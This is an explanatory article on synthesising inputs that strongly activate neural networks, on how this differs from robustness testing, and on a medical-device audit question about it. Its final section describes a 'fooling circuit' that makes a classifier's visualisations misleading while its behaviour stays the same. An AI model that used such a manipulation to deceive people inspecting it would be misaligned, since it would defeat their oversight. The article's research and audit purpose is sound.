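# Synthetic inputs that strongly activate a neural network, and whether synthetic data can test robustness

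## What synthesised inputs are and why manufacturers are asked about them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs come out right. Since nobody wrote the network's rules by hand, developers need other ways to find out what it responds to. One way is to have a computer construct an artificial input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, and then examine that input. Researchers call this search activation maximisation. Developers also construct artificial inputs to test how well a network performs when real cases are scarce. Both kinds of input are called synthetic data, so they are easy to confuse.

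European medical device manufacturers encounter activation maximisation in a questionnaire from Team-NB and IG-NB, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, dated 14 November 2024. Item 11 of section 6.4.3 reads: "Does the manufacturer consider synthesising data sets that particularly activate the model?" Team-NB is the European association of notified bodies, and IG-NB is the alliance of the German ones. EU member states designate notified bodies to assess whether products such as medical devices meet the law. The questionnaire lists a supporting regulation or standard under most questions, but it has only a slash under item 11 and the five items before it, so an auditor who asks about item 11 has no clause to cite.

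"Data sets" here almost certainly means single records, such as one image or one patient's values, rather than collections of test cases. Item 8 in the same list concerns the features that drove the model's decision "for individual data sets", which only makes sense for single records, and the German *Datensatz* commonly has that meaning. "The model" is also imprecise, because only a network's parts and outputs have levels of activation, and the item doesn't specify which of them the manufacturer should choose.

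### Where the item comes from

Five years earlier, *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019) had included nearly the same sentence in a list of review criteria: the manufacturer "has considered to synthesize data sets that activate the model particularly strong". Christian Johner runs an institute that advises device makers, and Christoph Molnar, then at LMU Munich, wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning. They compiled the guideline with several co-authors, and in January 2020 it went before a meeting on AI for health at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

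The 2019 version included two helpful notes that the 2024 version lacks. One was a footnote citing a visualisation tool by Jason Yosinski, a machine-learning researcher, as a source of examples. The other was a warning beside the criterion that the step depends on the machine-learning method and "cannot be demanded as a general best practice". The same warning appeared beside five neighbouring criteria, all about ways of explaining a model's predictions.

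Team-NB and IG-NB do not credit the guideline, but it is fairly safe to infer that their questionnaire is based on it. Two of the guideline's co-authors, Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad, both then at the testing company TÜV SÜD, also co-wrote the questionnaire. Whole passages are parallel, and the preliminary remarks even call the questionnaire "the guideline", in a sentence that closely follows one from 2019. IG-NB published its first public version on 6 November 2020, and the joint document replaces IG-NB's version 5.1. It is unclear at which of these steps the warning and the footnote dropped out.

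Team-NB and IG-NB present the questions as best practice from their authors' point of view, and do not claim that the list is complete or mandatory. The questions may feel less voluntary in an actual audit. *AI meets Medtech*, Bayern Innovativ's German-language guide for small manufacturers, builds on the notified bodies' question catalogue. It tells companies that auditors put these questions in this or similar form whenever the product file describes an AI component, and that the file must contain a documented answer to every question that applies. Still, under item 11, manufacturers need only "consider" the step, and Johner and Molnar asked them to justify only exclusions that are not obvious. A short written reason for skipping the step would therefore seem to answer the question.

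The questionnaire is based on the EU's two regulations for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. It leaves the specific requirements of the EU AI Act to a later comprehensive revision. In June 2026, the web page on which Team-NB and IG-NB (2024) publish the document still offered version 1 and said the revision was to follow. Web searches found no later version. Team-NB's *Position Paper on European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) is a separate document about the challenges of implementing the Act. Based on the public record, item 11 therefore still has its 2024 wording.

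### Units, activations and gradients

Take a network that reads chest X-rays and gives each one a score for pneumonia. Its input is a grid of brightness values, say 256 by 256, which makes 65,536 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its output is a single number between 0 and 1, and above some threshold the software flags the image for a radiologist. Between input and output lie layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero:

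a(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the incoming numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is the constant. The result, a(x), is the neuron's activation for that input.

A small example shows what it means to activate a neuron strongly. Suppose a neuron receives three neighbouring pixels with weights 1, 0 and −1, and its constant is zero. On a patch with brightness 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its activation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Its largest possible activation is 1, when the left pixel is white and the right pixel is black. So this neuron responds to an edge that runs from bright to dark, such as one border of a rib. The middle pixel can have any brightness because its weight is zero. Even in this small example, the strongest input is partly arbitrary, and a person looking at it could wrongly think the middle pixel's grey value was meaningful.

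A "unit" is whatever part of the network an investigator chooses to strongly activate. It can be a single neuron or an output, such as the pneumonia score here. It can also be a channel, which is the same small neuron applied at every position of the image, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons that the network has learned to use together.

Nobody can tell from the weights alone which input most strongly activates a unit deep inside the network, because too many weights interact. Activation maximisation searches for such an input using the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel gets brighter. If the slope at some pixel is 0.02, raising the brightness there by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.002. This estimate holds only for small changes, so the method shifts every pixel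 slightly in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the slopes and repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in training, which uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed.

On its own, this search tends to produce images that look like noise to a person. Investigators therefore add a prior, a constraint or a generator that keeps the image close to real data, and they call the combined method feature visualisation. A simpler alternative is to search a collection of real X-rays for those that activate the unit most, which are known as dataset examples.

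### Robustness and distribution shift

An activation is the output of one unit for one input. Robustness is how well the classifier keeps its performance over many patients when inputs change within the intended conditions of use, or somewhat beyond them.

Suppose the classifier finds 90 of every 100 pneumonias on images from the hospital that supplied its training data. A second hospital images patients lying down, using portable bedside machines, and its pictures are greyer. There the classifier finds 70 of every 100. The difference between the two sets of images is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. The 20 additional missed cases per 100 measure how much this shift reduces the classifier's performance. The classifier might still perform well under a different shift, such as a population with more elderly patients,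 so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the shift. Both figures require images with known diagnoses, because errors can't be identified without them.

Johner and Molnar used "distribution shift" for field data drifting away from the training data, which a manufacturer should watch for once its product is on the market. They also treated robustness as including how a system handles inputs that break its specification, such as incomplete records, wrong formats or out-of-range values. If the X-ray classifier receives a picture of a knee, it should return an error message instead of a pneumonia score.

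### Three kinds of artificial input

Optimised inputs are produced by activation maximisation and used to investigate what a unit responds to. They may help most when a network has learned the wrong cue. Johner and Molnar warned of "label leakage", where something irrelevant in the data reveals the correct answer. Their examples include skin-cancer pictures that always show a ruler, and a hospital from which all the severe cases come. If every pneumonia image in the training data carried one hospital's lettering in the corner, the classifier might base its score on the lettering and ignore the lung. An image optimised for the pneumonia output might then contain letter-like strokes, which would give the developer a reason to re-examine the data. The image could not be used to measure how many patients the classifier gets wrong, because it shows no patient and so has no diagnosis against which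 to check the score, even if the score reaches 0.99.

Altered real cases start with an actual X-ray whose diagnosis a doctor has established. The developer adds noise, blurs the image, rotates it by a few degrees or lowers its contrast, then compares the classifier's scores before and after. As long as the signs of disease stay visible, the original diagnosis still applies, and each wrong score counts as an error. This tests robustness, meaning whether the classifier stays correct when one feature of the image changes, but only for the changes the developer thought to make.

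One sort of alteration, the adversarial attack, uses similar mathematics to activation maximisation. The attacker uses the gradient to find a change to a real image, often too faint for a radiologist to notice, that pushes the output to a wrong answer. Unlike an optimised input, the altered image stays close to a real patient's image, so there is a correct answer to judge the attack against. Team-NB and IG-NB treat such attacks as a security risk and ask manufacturers what they have done to harden their algorithms against them.

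Generated or simulated cases are meant to resemble real ones. A developer might compute how X-rays travel through a digital model of a chest, or train a second network on real images until it produces new ones. The aim is to learn how the classifier would perform on kinds of patients for whom there are too few real images. Simulated data is also attractive because collecting real data can be expensive and slow. Bayern Innovativ warns that preparing a data collection can take 10 to 20 months and suggests that companies check whether simulated data would be enough.

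For that to work, each generated image must be a valid test input, meaning that it could occur in use and its correct label is known. Together, the images also need fidelity, or closeness to the statistical and structural properties of real data, and representativeness, or coverage of the patients and conditions the device will meet. The ITU (2022), in a good-practice paper on AI for health, notes that the distribution of data may be unrepresentative even when every individual record meets its specification. It also warns against "over-curation", such as leaving out poor-quality MRI scans that are common in practice. A generator could easily fail in the same way. If it produced a thousand convincing X-rays of clear, well-placed pneumonias in middle-aged men, the detection rate would be misleadingly high and have little bearing on performance on a bedside machine in intensive care.

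Item 11, read with its history, concerns optimised inputs. The three items before it in the questionnaire deal with explanation: which features drove a decision, how far they would have to change to alter it, and how predictions depend on them. Team-NB and IG-NB do not claim there that a strongly activating input demonstrates robustness, and they do not state what a manufacturer should conclude from one. They ask about changed or unsuitable inputs under other headings: how the system behaves when inputs miss the requirements, what risks arise with a different patient population or environment, and how the manufacturer will detect drift after launch. The most closely related item in the same list is item 6, on how the manufacturer determined the boundaries of safe operation, with worst-case and out-of-boundary analysis as examples. The maker of the X-ray classifier could answer item 11 with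 synthesised images and a commentary on what they revealed, but would still need to answer item 6 separately.

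## How an input that strongly activates a network is computed

### The objective and the search

A developer who synthesises an image for the pneumonia output wants a high activation, but also wants an image that a person can make sense of. Most methods combine the two aims in one formula:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the activation for the input x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less realistic. The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the penalty counts. When λ is zero, only the activation matters. "Arg max" means the input at which the expression in brackets is largest, and x* stands for that input.

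The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They trained small networks on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. For units in the second and third layers, they then ran this procedure:

1. Fill the image with random brightness values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
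4. Rescale the image so that its length matches the average length of the real examples.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

The length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without step 4, the search could often raise the activation just by making all the numbers bigger. Many later methods use a penalty instead of rescaling. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write one step of the penalised search as

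new x = x + ε₁ · (gradient of a) − ε₂ · (gradient of R)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes, and their ratio does the work of λ.

This procedure can get stuck on a local peak, so it doesn't guarantee the highest possible activation. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most of them produced roughly the same pattern. They also tested each finished pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated only its own unit. They let pixel values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because enforcing that range made the digit images worse, which means that even the earliest optimised inputs could contain values that no real image has.

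Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to convolutional networks, which became the standard design for classifying photographs. Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several penalties because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. They released their software openly, and it is probably the tool cited in the footnote of Johner and Molnar's guideline.

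### An example with two inputs

Take a unit with two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −2, and allow only inputs of length 1 or less. Its activation is

a(x) = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2)

The weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights. The weights have length 5, so the best input is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3.

Now suppose x₁ measures the brightness of an image and x₂ its graininess, and the hospital's scanner removes all grain, so every real input has x₂ = 0. The real input with the highest activation is (1, 0), at 3 − 2 = 1. The synthesised optimum has three times that activation, and no image from this scanner resembles it.

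The search can start from the real input that activates the unit most strongly. The gradient is (3, 4) wherever the unit is active, so with a step size of 0.1, each step adds (0.3, 0.4) to the input. The result is longer than 1, so the program scales it back to length 1.

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Step 1 | (1.3, 0.4) | (0.96, 0.29) | 2.04 |
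| Step 2 | (1.26, 0.69) | (0.88, 0.48) | 2.56 |

Further steps approach (0.6, 0.8). The first step already moves away from the real data, because the direction of steepest increase is partly along x₂. A search that starts at (0, 0) can't move, because the sum there is −2 and both the activation and its slope are zero. Maximising the sum instead of the activation avoids this problem. Erhan and colleagues did so, although their networks computed the activation with an S-shaped function that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

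A penalty moves the best input closer to the data. If R(x) = x₂², the penalty grows with the distance from real inputs. The best input is (0.8, 0.6) with activation 2.8 when λ = 1.46, about (0.95, 0.30) with activation 2.07 when λ = 5, and nearly (1, 0.04) with activation 1.15 when λ = 50. There is no single correct value of λ. A higher value gives a more realistic input, but that input reveals less about the larger weight, 4.

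### Why the unconstrained result looks like noise

Images have far more than two inputs, which makes it much easier for the search to end up with an input unlike the data. The X-ray classifier from the previous section has 65,536 pixels. Suppose the activation's slope with respect to each pixel is only 0.001 or −0.001. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, a change too faint to see, would raise it by about 65,536 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.66. These shifts don't have to form any shape, so the search can produce a large activation from fine speckle that looks nothing like a lung.

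The network's design adds to the problem. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to layers that move across the image several pixels at a time or merge neighbouring values. Gradients calculated back through these layers are systematically larger for some pixels than for their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern. They think this is an important part of the explanation but say that nobody fully understands the patterns.

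Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, without applying any penalty. They obtained coloured noise, which the network classified as a bell pepper. When the search starts from a real photograph instead of a random image, it easily produces an adversarial example. Both images show that the unit responds to such patterns, but they don't help a person understand how it behaves on ordinary images. The developer needs a prior for that.

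### Priors that need no second network

The oldest priors assume that real images are smooth. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

In a row of four pixels, the penalty is 3 for the speckle 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 for the clean edge 0, 0, 1, 1, and zero for uniform grey. The penalty is largest for noise, but it also discourages edges. Blurring the image slightly at every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it blurs less across sharp boundaries. If a classifier relied on thin lines in the lung, any of these methods could weaken the pattern the developer was looking for.

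Another approach is to assume that small movements don't matter. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels, turns it by a few degrees or changes its size slightly, so the search maximises the average activation over many such versions. Speckle tends to average out because it depends on the exact position of every pixel, while the edge of a rib remains. The assumption is reasonable for most objects, but it would be wrong for a unit that responds to a mark in one exact position.

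Olah and his co-authors also changed how the search moves from one image to the next. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall shading to narrow ones that carry fine detail. In Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts the strengths and positions of these waves instead of individual pixels. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and removed the correlations between colours that they had measured in the training images. In principle, these changes affect which peak of the activation the search is likely to reach, but not where the peaks are. The method is based on the assumption that it is best to look first for images with the broad structure typical of photographs.

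Molnar briefly covers most of these techniques in *Learned Features*, a chapter of his textbook. The techniques worked fairly well on the networks of the mid-2010s but less well on later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method to synthesise images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. The synthesised images contained much more fine detail than real photographs, a difference the researchers had not seen with older networks.

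Their own method, MACO, therefore turns the penalty into a fixed rule. Each wave has a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its crests lie. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over real photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x* = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ*)), where φ* maximises the average of a(τ(x))

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ the phases, F⁻¹ the calculation that adds the waves into an image, and τ a random crop with some added noise. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values the search adjusts, and there is no λ to choose. Fel and colleagues justify the rule with psychological experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

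MACO assumes that the magnitudes of an average photograph suit the unit under study. A developer of an X-ray classifier would presumably have to recompute them from X-rays. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could also hide a fault, because an image may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a false cue that a network has learned. The hospital lettering in the earlier example could be such a cue, since sharp strokes need strong fine waves and most of an X-ray has few.

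### Priors learned from real data

Even a smooth, stable image can be badly assembled. Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with several pieces of pepper scattered across them, because adding another shiny green patch is an easy way to raise the activation. In 2016 Nguyen and several co-authors tackled this with a generator network. They trained a network G to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into an image that looks as close as possible to a real photograph. The search then changes the code h and leaves the drawing to the generator:

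h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − λR(h)]

The resulting images have more natural colours and more coherent objects than earlier ones. However, the method can only find images that the generator can produce. In the two-input example, a generator trained on the hospital's scans would produce only points of the form (h, 0). The search would return (1, 0) with an activation of 1, and the developer would not learn that the unit responds to grain. The first version also produced images with little variety, so the team later added a learned prior on the codes and random noise at every step.

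*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those of a set of real reference images, rather than for one that maximises the target activation. For a class output, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit deeper inside the network, the references are the cropped patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

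VITAL compares the activations of the synthesised image with those of a reference by rank. Suppose one channel produces the activations 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 at three positions of the synthesised image, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 at three positions of the reference. Sorting both sets and pairing them in order matches 0.9 with 0.7, 0.8 with 0.2, and 0.1 with 0.1. The mean squared difference is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13. Most of this error comes from the second high activation, 0.8, which has no counterpart in the reference, so the search removes the repeated pattern. VITAL sums these errors over several layers and adds small penalties on total variation and pixel intensity.

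An image synthesised to match real images picks up whatever they have in common. If a unit responds to birds' beaks and most of the reference patches contain grass, the synthesised image will also contain grass. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit's response. This weighting seems essential for finding false cues, because if every reference X-ray carried the hospital's lettering, plain matching could reproduce the lettering whether or not the classifier used it.

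VITAL did much better than MACO in published comparisons. Görgün and colleagues synthesised images to strongly activate the class outputs of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and had the same network classify them. It assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images and 29.4% of MACO's to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs.

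These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers correctly recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images for a similar network. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and MACO's quality may depend heavily on such settings. Fel and colleagues made images of 512 by 512 pixels, while Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224. VITAL's images are also to be expected to resemble their class, since they were modelled on real photographs of it. Both teams also ran trials with people, which are a better guide to whether the images explain anything.

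The newest priors are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model that takes a text prompt, and searches for a numerical version of the prompt that makes the diffusion model produce strongly activating images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that this method can only find what a prompt can express. Prompts work well for concepts like "dog", but many units inside a network respond to textures or shapes that have no name. The same objection applies to DEXTER, a related system.

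Their alternative, EnergyDPS, works without a prompt. At each denoising step, it predicts what the finished image will look like, calculates the gradient of the activation for that prediction, and nudges the image in that direction. The aim is to draw samples from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β a(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and β sets the strength of the nudge. Suppose 99% of images have an activation of 1 and 1% have an activation of 5. With β = 1, the strongly activating ones make up about 36% of the samples, and with β = 2 about 97%. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to the original p, using a standard measure called KL divergence.

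EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer were tested on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a large vision network, after each method was tuned to reach a similar activation. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On another measure it scored 6.78, barely above DiffExplainer's 6.75. Images that look like good photographs score higher on such measures, which gives a diffusion model an advantage. The matched activations are more informative, because they show that the EnergyDPS images stayed realistic while activating the features nearly as strongly. EnergyDPS is slower than MACO and needs more memory.

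### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Olah and colleagues arrange all these methods on a scale from unconstrained search to a search through real data. The result of an unconstrained search depends only on the network, but it is noise. Searching real data gives realistic images but can't separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. Methods that use generator networks are close to the real-data end of the scale, and Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of their images come from the network being studied and which from the generator.

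Simple penalties have this problem too. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). Zhou and colleagues point out that the factor exp(−λR(x)) is then a hidden assumption about what images are like. When R is total variation, the assumption is that uniform grey is the most probable image.

They also argue that the most probable input can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has around 60. Similarly, an optimised image combines every property that raises the activation, including properties that hardly ever occur together. EnergyDPS avoids this by drawing samples instead of searching for the most probable image, although the samples still depend on what the diffusion model learned from its training data.

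Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off by removing parts of MACO one after another. The complete method gave an average class output of 5.12. After they had removed the transparency mask (which hides unimportant areas), the random crops and the noise, the output rose to 11.7, but the measured distance from real images of the class also rose, from 572 to 707.

Some priors give both stronger activation and more realistic images than others. In the same test, the older Fourier method with its usual transformations reached an output of only 3.22 at a distance of 673, while MACO reached a higher output at a smaller distance. A developer can check a result by running the search with two or three different priors. A shape that appears under all of them probably comes from the network, while one that appears only with a generator may well come from the generator.

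### Choosing what to maximise

The developer also has to choose which part of the network a(x) measures. Maximising a single neuron at one position gives a small local pattern, and maximising a channel usually gives a repeated texture. Maximising a whole layer produces the dream-like pictures known as DeepDream.

Most classifiers calculate a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a search for an input that strongly activates a class can maximize either its raw score or its probability. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Raising its score to 3 increases the probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the other score to 0. A search for high probability may therefore mostly remove signs of the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximizing raw scores, though they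 were not certain that this was why the images looked better.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for maximising the probability instead. They say an image optimised for the raw score of "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate "impala" as well, because the animals look alike, whereas maximising the probability makes the image show what is distinctive about the hartebeest. Olah and colleagues accept probabilities as a target when there is a strong learned prior, so the disagreement mostly concerns weaker priors. For a classifier with a single pneumonia score, there is a more practical reason to use the raw value. If the usual S-shaped function turns the raw value into a score, a raw value of −6 gives a score of 0.0025 and a slope of about the same size, so a search that maximises the score would barely move from there.

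Another difficulty is that one neuron inside the network may respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers now often separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active for any one image. The developer then maximises the activation along one of these directions, usually called a feature.

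Whether autoencoder features help depends on the network. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, took the six neurons or autoencoder features that contributed most to a prediction and used MACO to synthesise an image that activated them together. They then checked whether the network's prediction for the synthesised image matched its original prediction. For a vision transformer, the match rate was 11% with neurons and 99% with autoencoder features. For ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, it was 92% with neurons and 80% with autoencoder features. A manufacturer with a convolutional classifier may therefore gain little from using autoencoder features.

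The developer can also change the network to test whether a feature affects its output, which an image alone can't establish. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximised an autoencoder feature of ResNet-18, and the image developed from noise through circular shapes into a golf-ball texture. He then suppressed the main feature for "church" in the network's weights, which reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes.

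Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended the search to features inside diffusion models, so here the diffusion model is the network under study, not the prior. A diffusion model runs many times per image, at different noise levels called time-steps, and a feature may be active at only some of them. Their method, LVO, picks up to three time-steps at which the feature is most often active and runs a separate search for each. It optimises the compressed version of the image that the model works on. Before each pass, it can add the amount of noise the model expects at that time-step, though the authors could not tell whether this helped. Extra penalties keep the compressed values within their normal range.

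Every search collapsed into noise unless it started from an image that the authors made by amplifying the feature while the model generated a picture. That starting image could already have contained what the search was meant to find. This may have partly happened in one of the two detailed examples, where the amplified pictures already contained grey-beige strokes and the finished images showed colourful diagonal ones. In the other example, the amplified pictures were mostly uniform grey-blue, but the finished images showed a human figure. The finished images matched real examples in both cases. The evidence is still thin, because the authors tuned the method on 30 features and 30 ordinary channels and judged the results by eye.

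LVO also shows that a very high activation does not indicate a meaningful image. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. An ordinary channel reached 14.3, far above its usual 3 to 5, but the resulting image was only a jumble of fur, eyes and paws.

### Text and tables

The methods so far rely on small changes to the input, which are possible with brightness but not with words. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The network calculates with each token's embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. A gradient step would move an embedding to a point between the embeddings of actual tokens, which corresponds to no text. Trying every sequence is impractical, since a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of twelve tokens.

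The gradient can still produce a shortlist. For each position, the program estimates how the activation would change if another token took the place of the current one:

estimated change = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0.5, 0.5), switching to a token at (1, 0) would change the activation by an estimated 1.5, and switching to one at (0, 1) would change it by an estimated −1.5. Swapping a token is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong. The program therefore runs the network on the replacements with the highest estimates, keeps the best and repeats.

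Without a prior, searching for text that strongly activates a network tends to give gibberish, much as the same search with images gives speckle. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson et al., 2024) adds a measure of fluency, which is the probability a language model assigns to the text. The method keeps a range of prompts, from readable ones with moderate activation to stranger ones with high activation, so the developer can see the whole trade-off instead of fixing λ in advance. The prior has the same side effect as with images: a fluent prompt partly reflects the kind of writing to which the language model assigns high probability.

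Tables of patient data combine both situations. Age and blood pressure can change gradually, but sex or the presence of diabetes can't. The developer has to put the numerical columns on comparable scales, set a permitted range for each, and run separate searches for the different categories. The developer also has to set rules for the relationships between columns. If a model has a positive weight for diastolic blood pressure and a negative one for systolic, an unconstrained search will push the diastolic value above the systolic one, which is impossible in a patient.

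Many models for tables aren't neural networks, and gradient ascent doesn't work on some of them. For example, a decision tree might assign high risk to every patient with a potassium level above 5.5. Its output jumps at that value and the slope is zero on either side, so gradient ascent can't improve the input. This fits Johner and Molnar's warning that the step depends on the machine-learning method. Other kinds of search are possible, and for a small table the developer can try every combination of values. Six columns with ten values each give a million artificial records, which most models can score quickly. The resulting record is also easier to interpret than an optimised image, because each column has a name.

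### Searching real data instead

Dataset examples are the real inputs that activate a unit most. Finding them requires no gradient or penalty, and they are certain to be realistic. A developer can also look at real inputs with medium or low activation, whereas optimisation normally produces only inputs with extreme activation.

One weakness is that the collection may not contain the most informative images. Researchers commonly look at the nine images that activate a unit most strongly, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that these may show only one of several things the unit responds to. It is also often unclear which part of an image matters. If the strongest examples all show a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch.

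A fixed activation threshold can also cause a problem when high activations are rare. According to Zhou and colleagues, most examples above the threshold are then only just above it, so a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning. They showed this in a simulation with two-dimensional data, so the size of the effect in real image collections is uncertain.

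In the two-input example, the search through real data returns (1, 0) and optimisation returns (0.6, 0.8). As long as the hospital keeps its scanner, the first answer describes everything the unit will encounter, and the unit's response to grain is irrelevant. If the hospital buys a scanner that leaves grain in the picture, that response will matter. The optimised input reveals it in advance, which no search of the old images could do, but doesn't show how many diagnoses the grain will affect.

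Using both methods can correct errors that either would leave in place. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimised several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mainly responds to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to dog fur.

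## What proofs and deliberately altered networks show about reliability

A developer can confirm that an optimised image activates its unit by feeding the image back into the network and measuring the activation. It is less certain that the image shows what the unit does with ordinary inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that their visualisations became misleading. They also tested whether an unaltered network processes visualisations and photographs similarly, and proved limits on what anyone can predict from a function's maximum.

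### What "unreliable" means

Geirhos and his co-authors call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal version reverses this. It requires two units u and v for which

m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

where m(u) is the picture that method m produces for unit u. The formal version describes the more serious failure, because nobody can infer a unit's behaviour from a picture that fits two different behaviours.

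The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". In the previous section's example, a unit had weights of 3 for brightness and 4 for grain, and the scanner removed all grain. Changing the second weight to 0 leaves the unit's activation the same for every image from that scanner, but moves the optimised input from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). The method is therefore unreliable by the verbal definition. Yet the change in the optimised input is correct, because only the original unit responds to grain, and a scanner that preserved grain would reveal the difference. The definition therefore suits a developer who wants to explain behaviour on familiar data, but it is too strict for one looking for responses outside that data.

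### Two ways to plant a false picture

The first manipulation is a "fooling circuit" of six units, which Geirhos and his co-authors added to Inception-V1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Suppose output F responds to feathers and output D to doughnuts. The aim is a new unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its visualisation. A small added classifier, E, gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. Units B and C act as gates:

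B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 100, a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1 gives B = 0, C = 8 and A = 8, the same as F. An image from the search with F = 2, D = 3 and E = 0 gives B = 3, C = 0 and A = 3, the same as D. Small changes to that image leave C at zero, so A has the same gradient as D, and the search produces an image of a doughnut.

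The circuit works because E can easily tell photographs from the search's images, which start as noise and never come to look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The visualisations could show another unit's picture or even the Mona Lisa. Switching off the random shifts and rotations changed the visualisations considerably, but E recognised them just as well.

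They also proved that a network of this kind exists whenever real images and the images along the search path do not overlap. A prior that produces more realistic images should make E's task harder, but the experiments used the older method of Olah and colleagues and so do not show how much harder.

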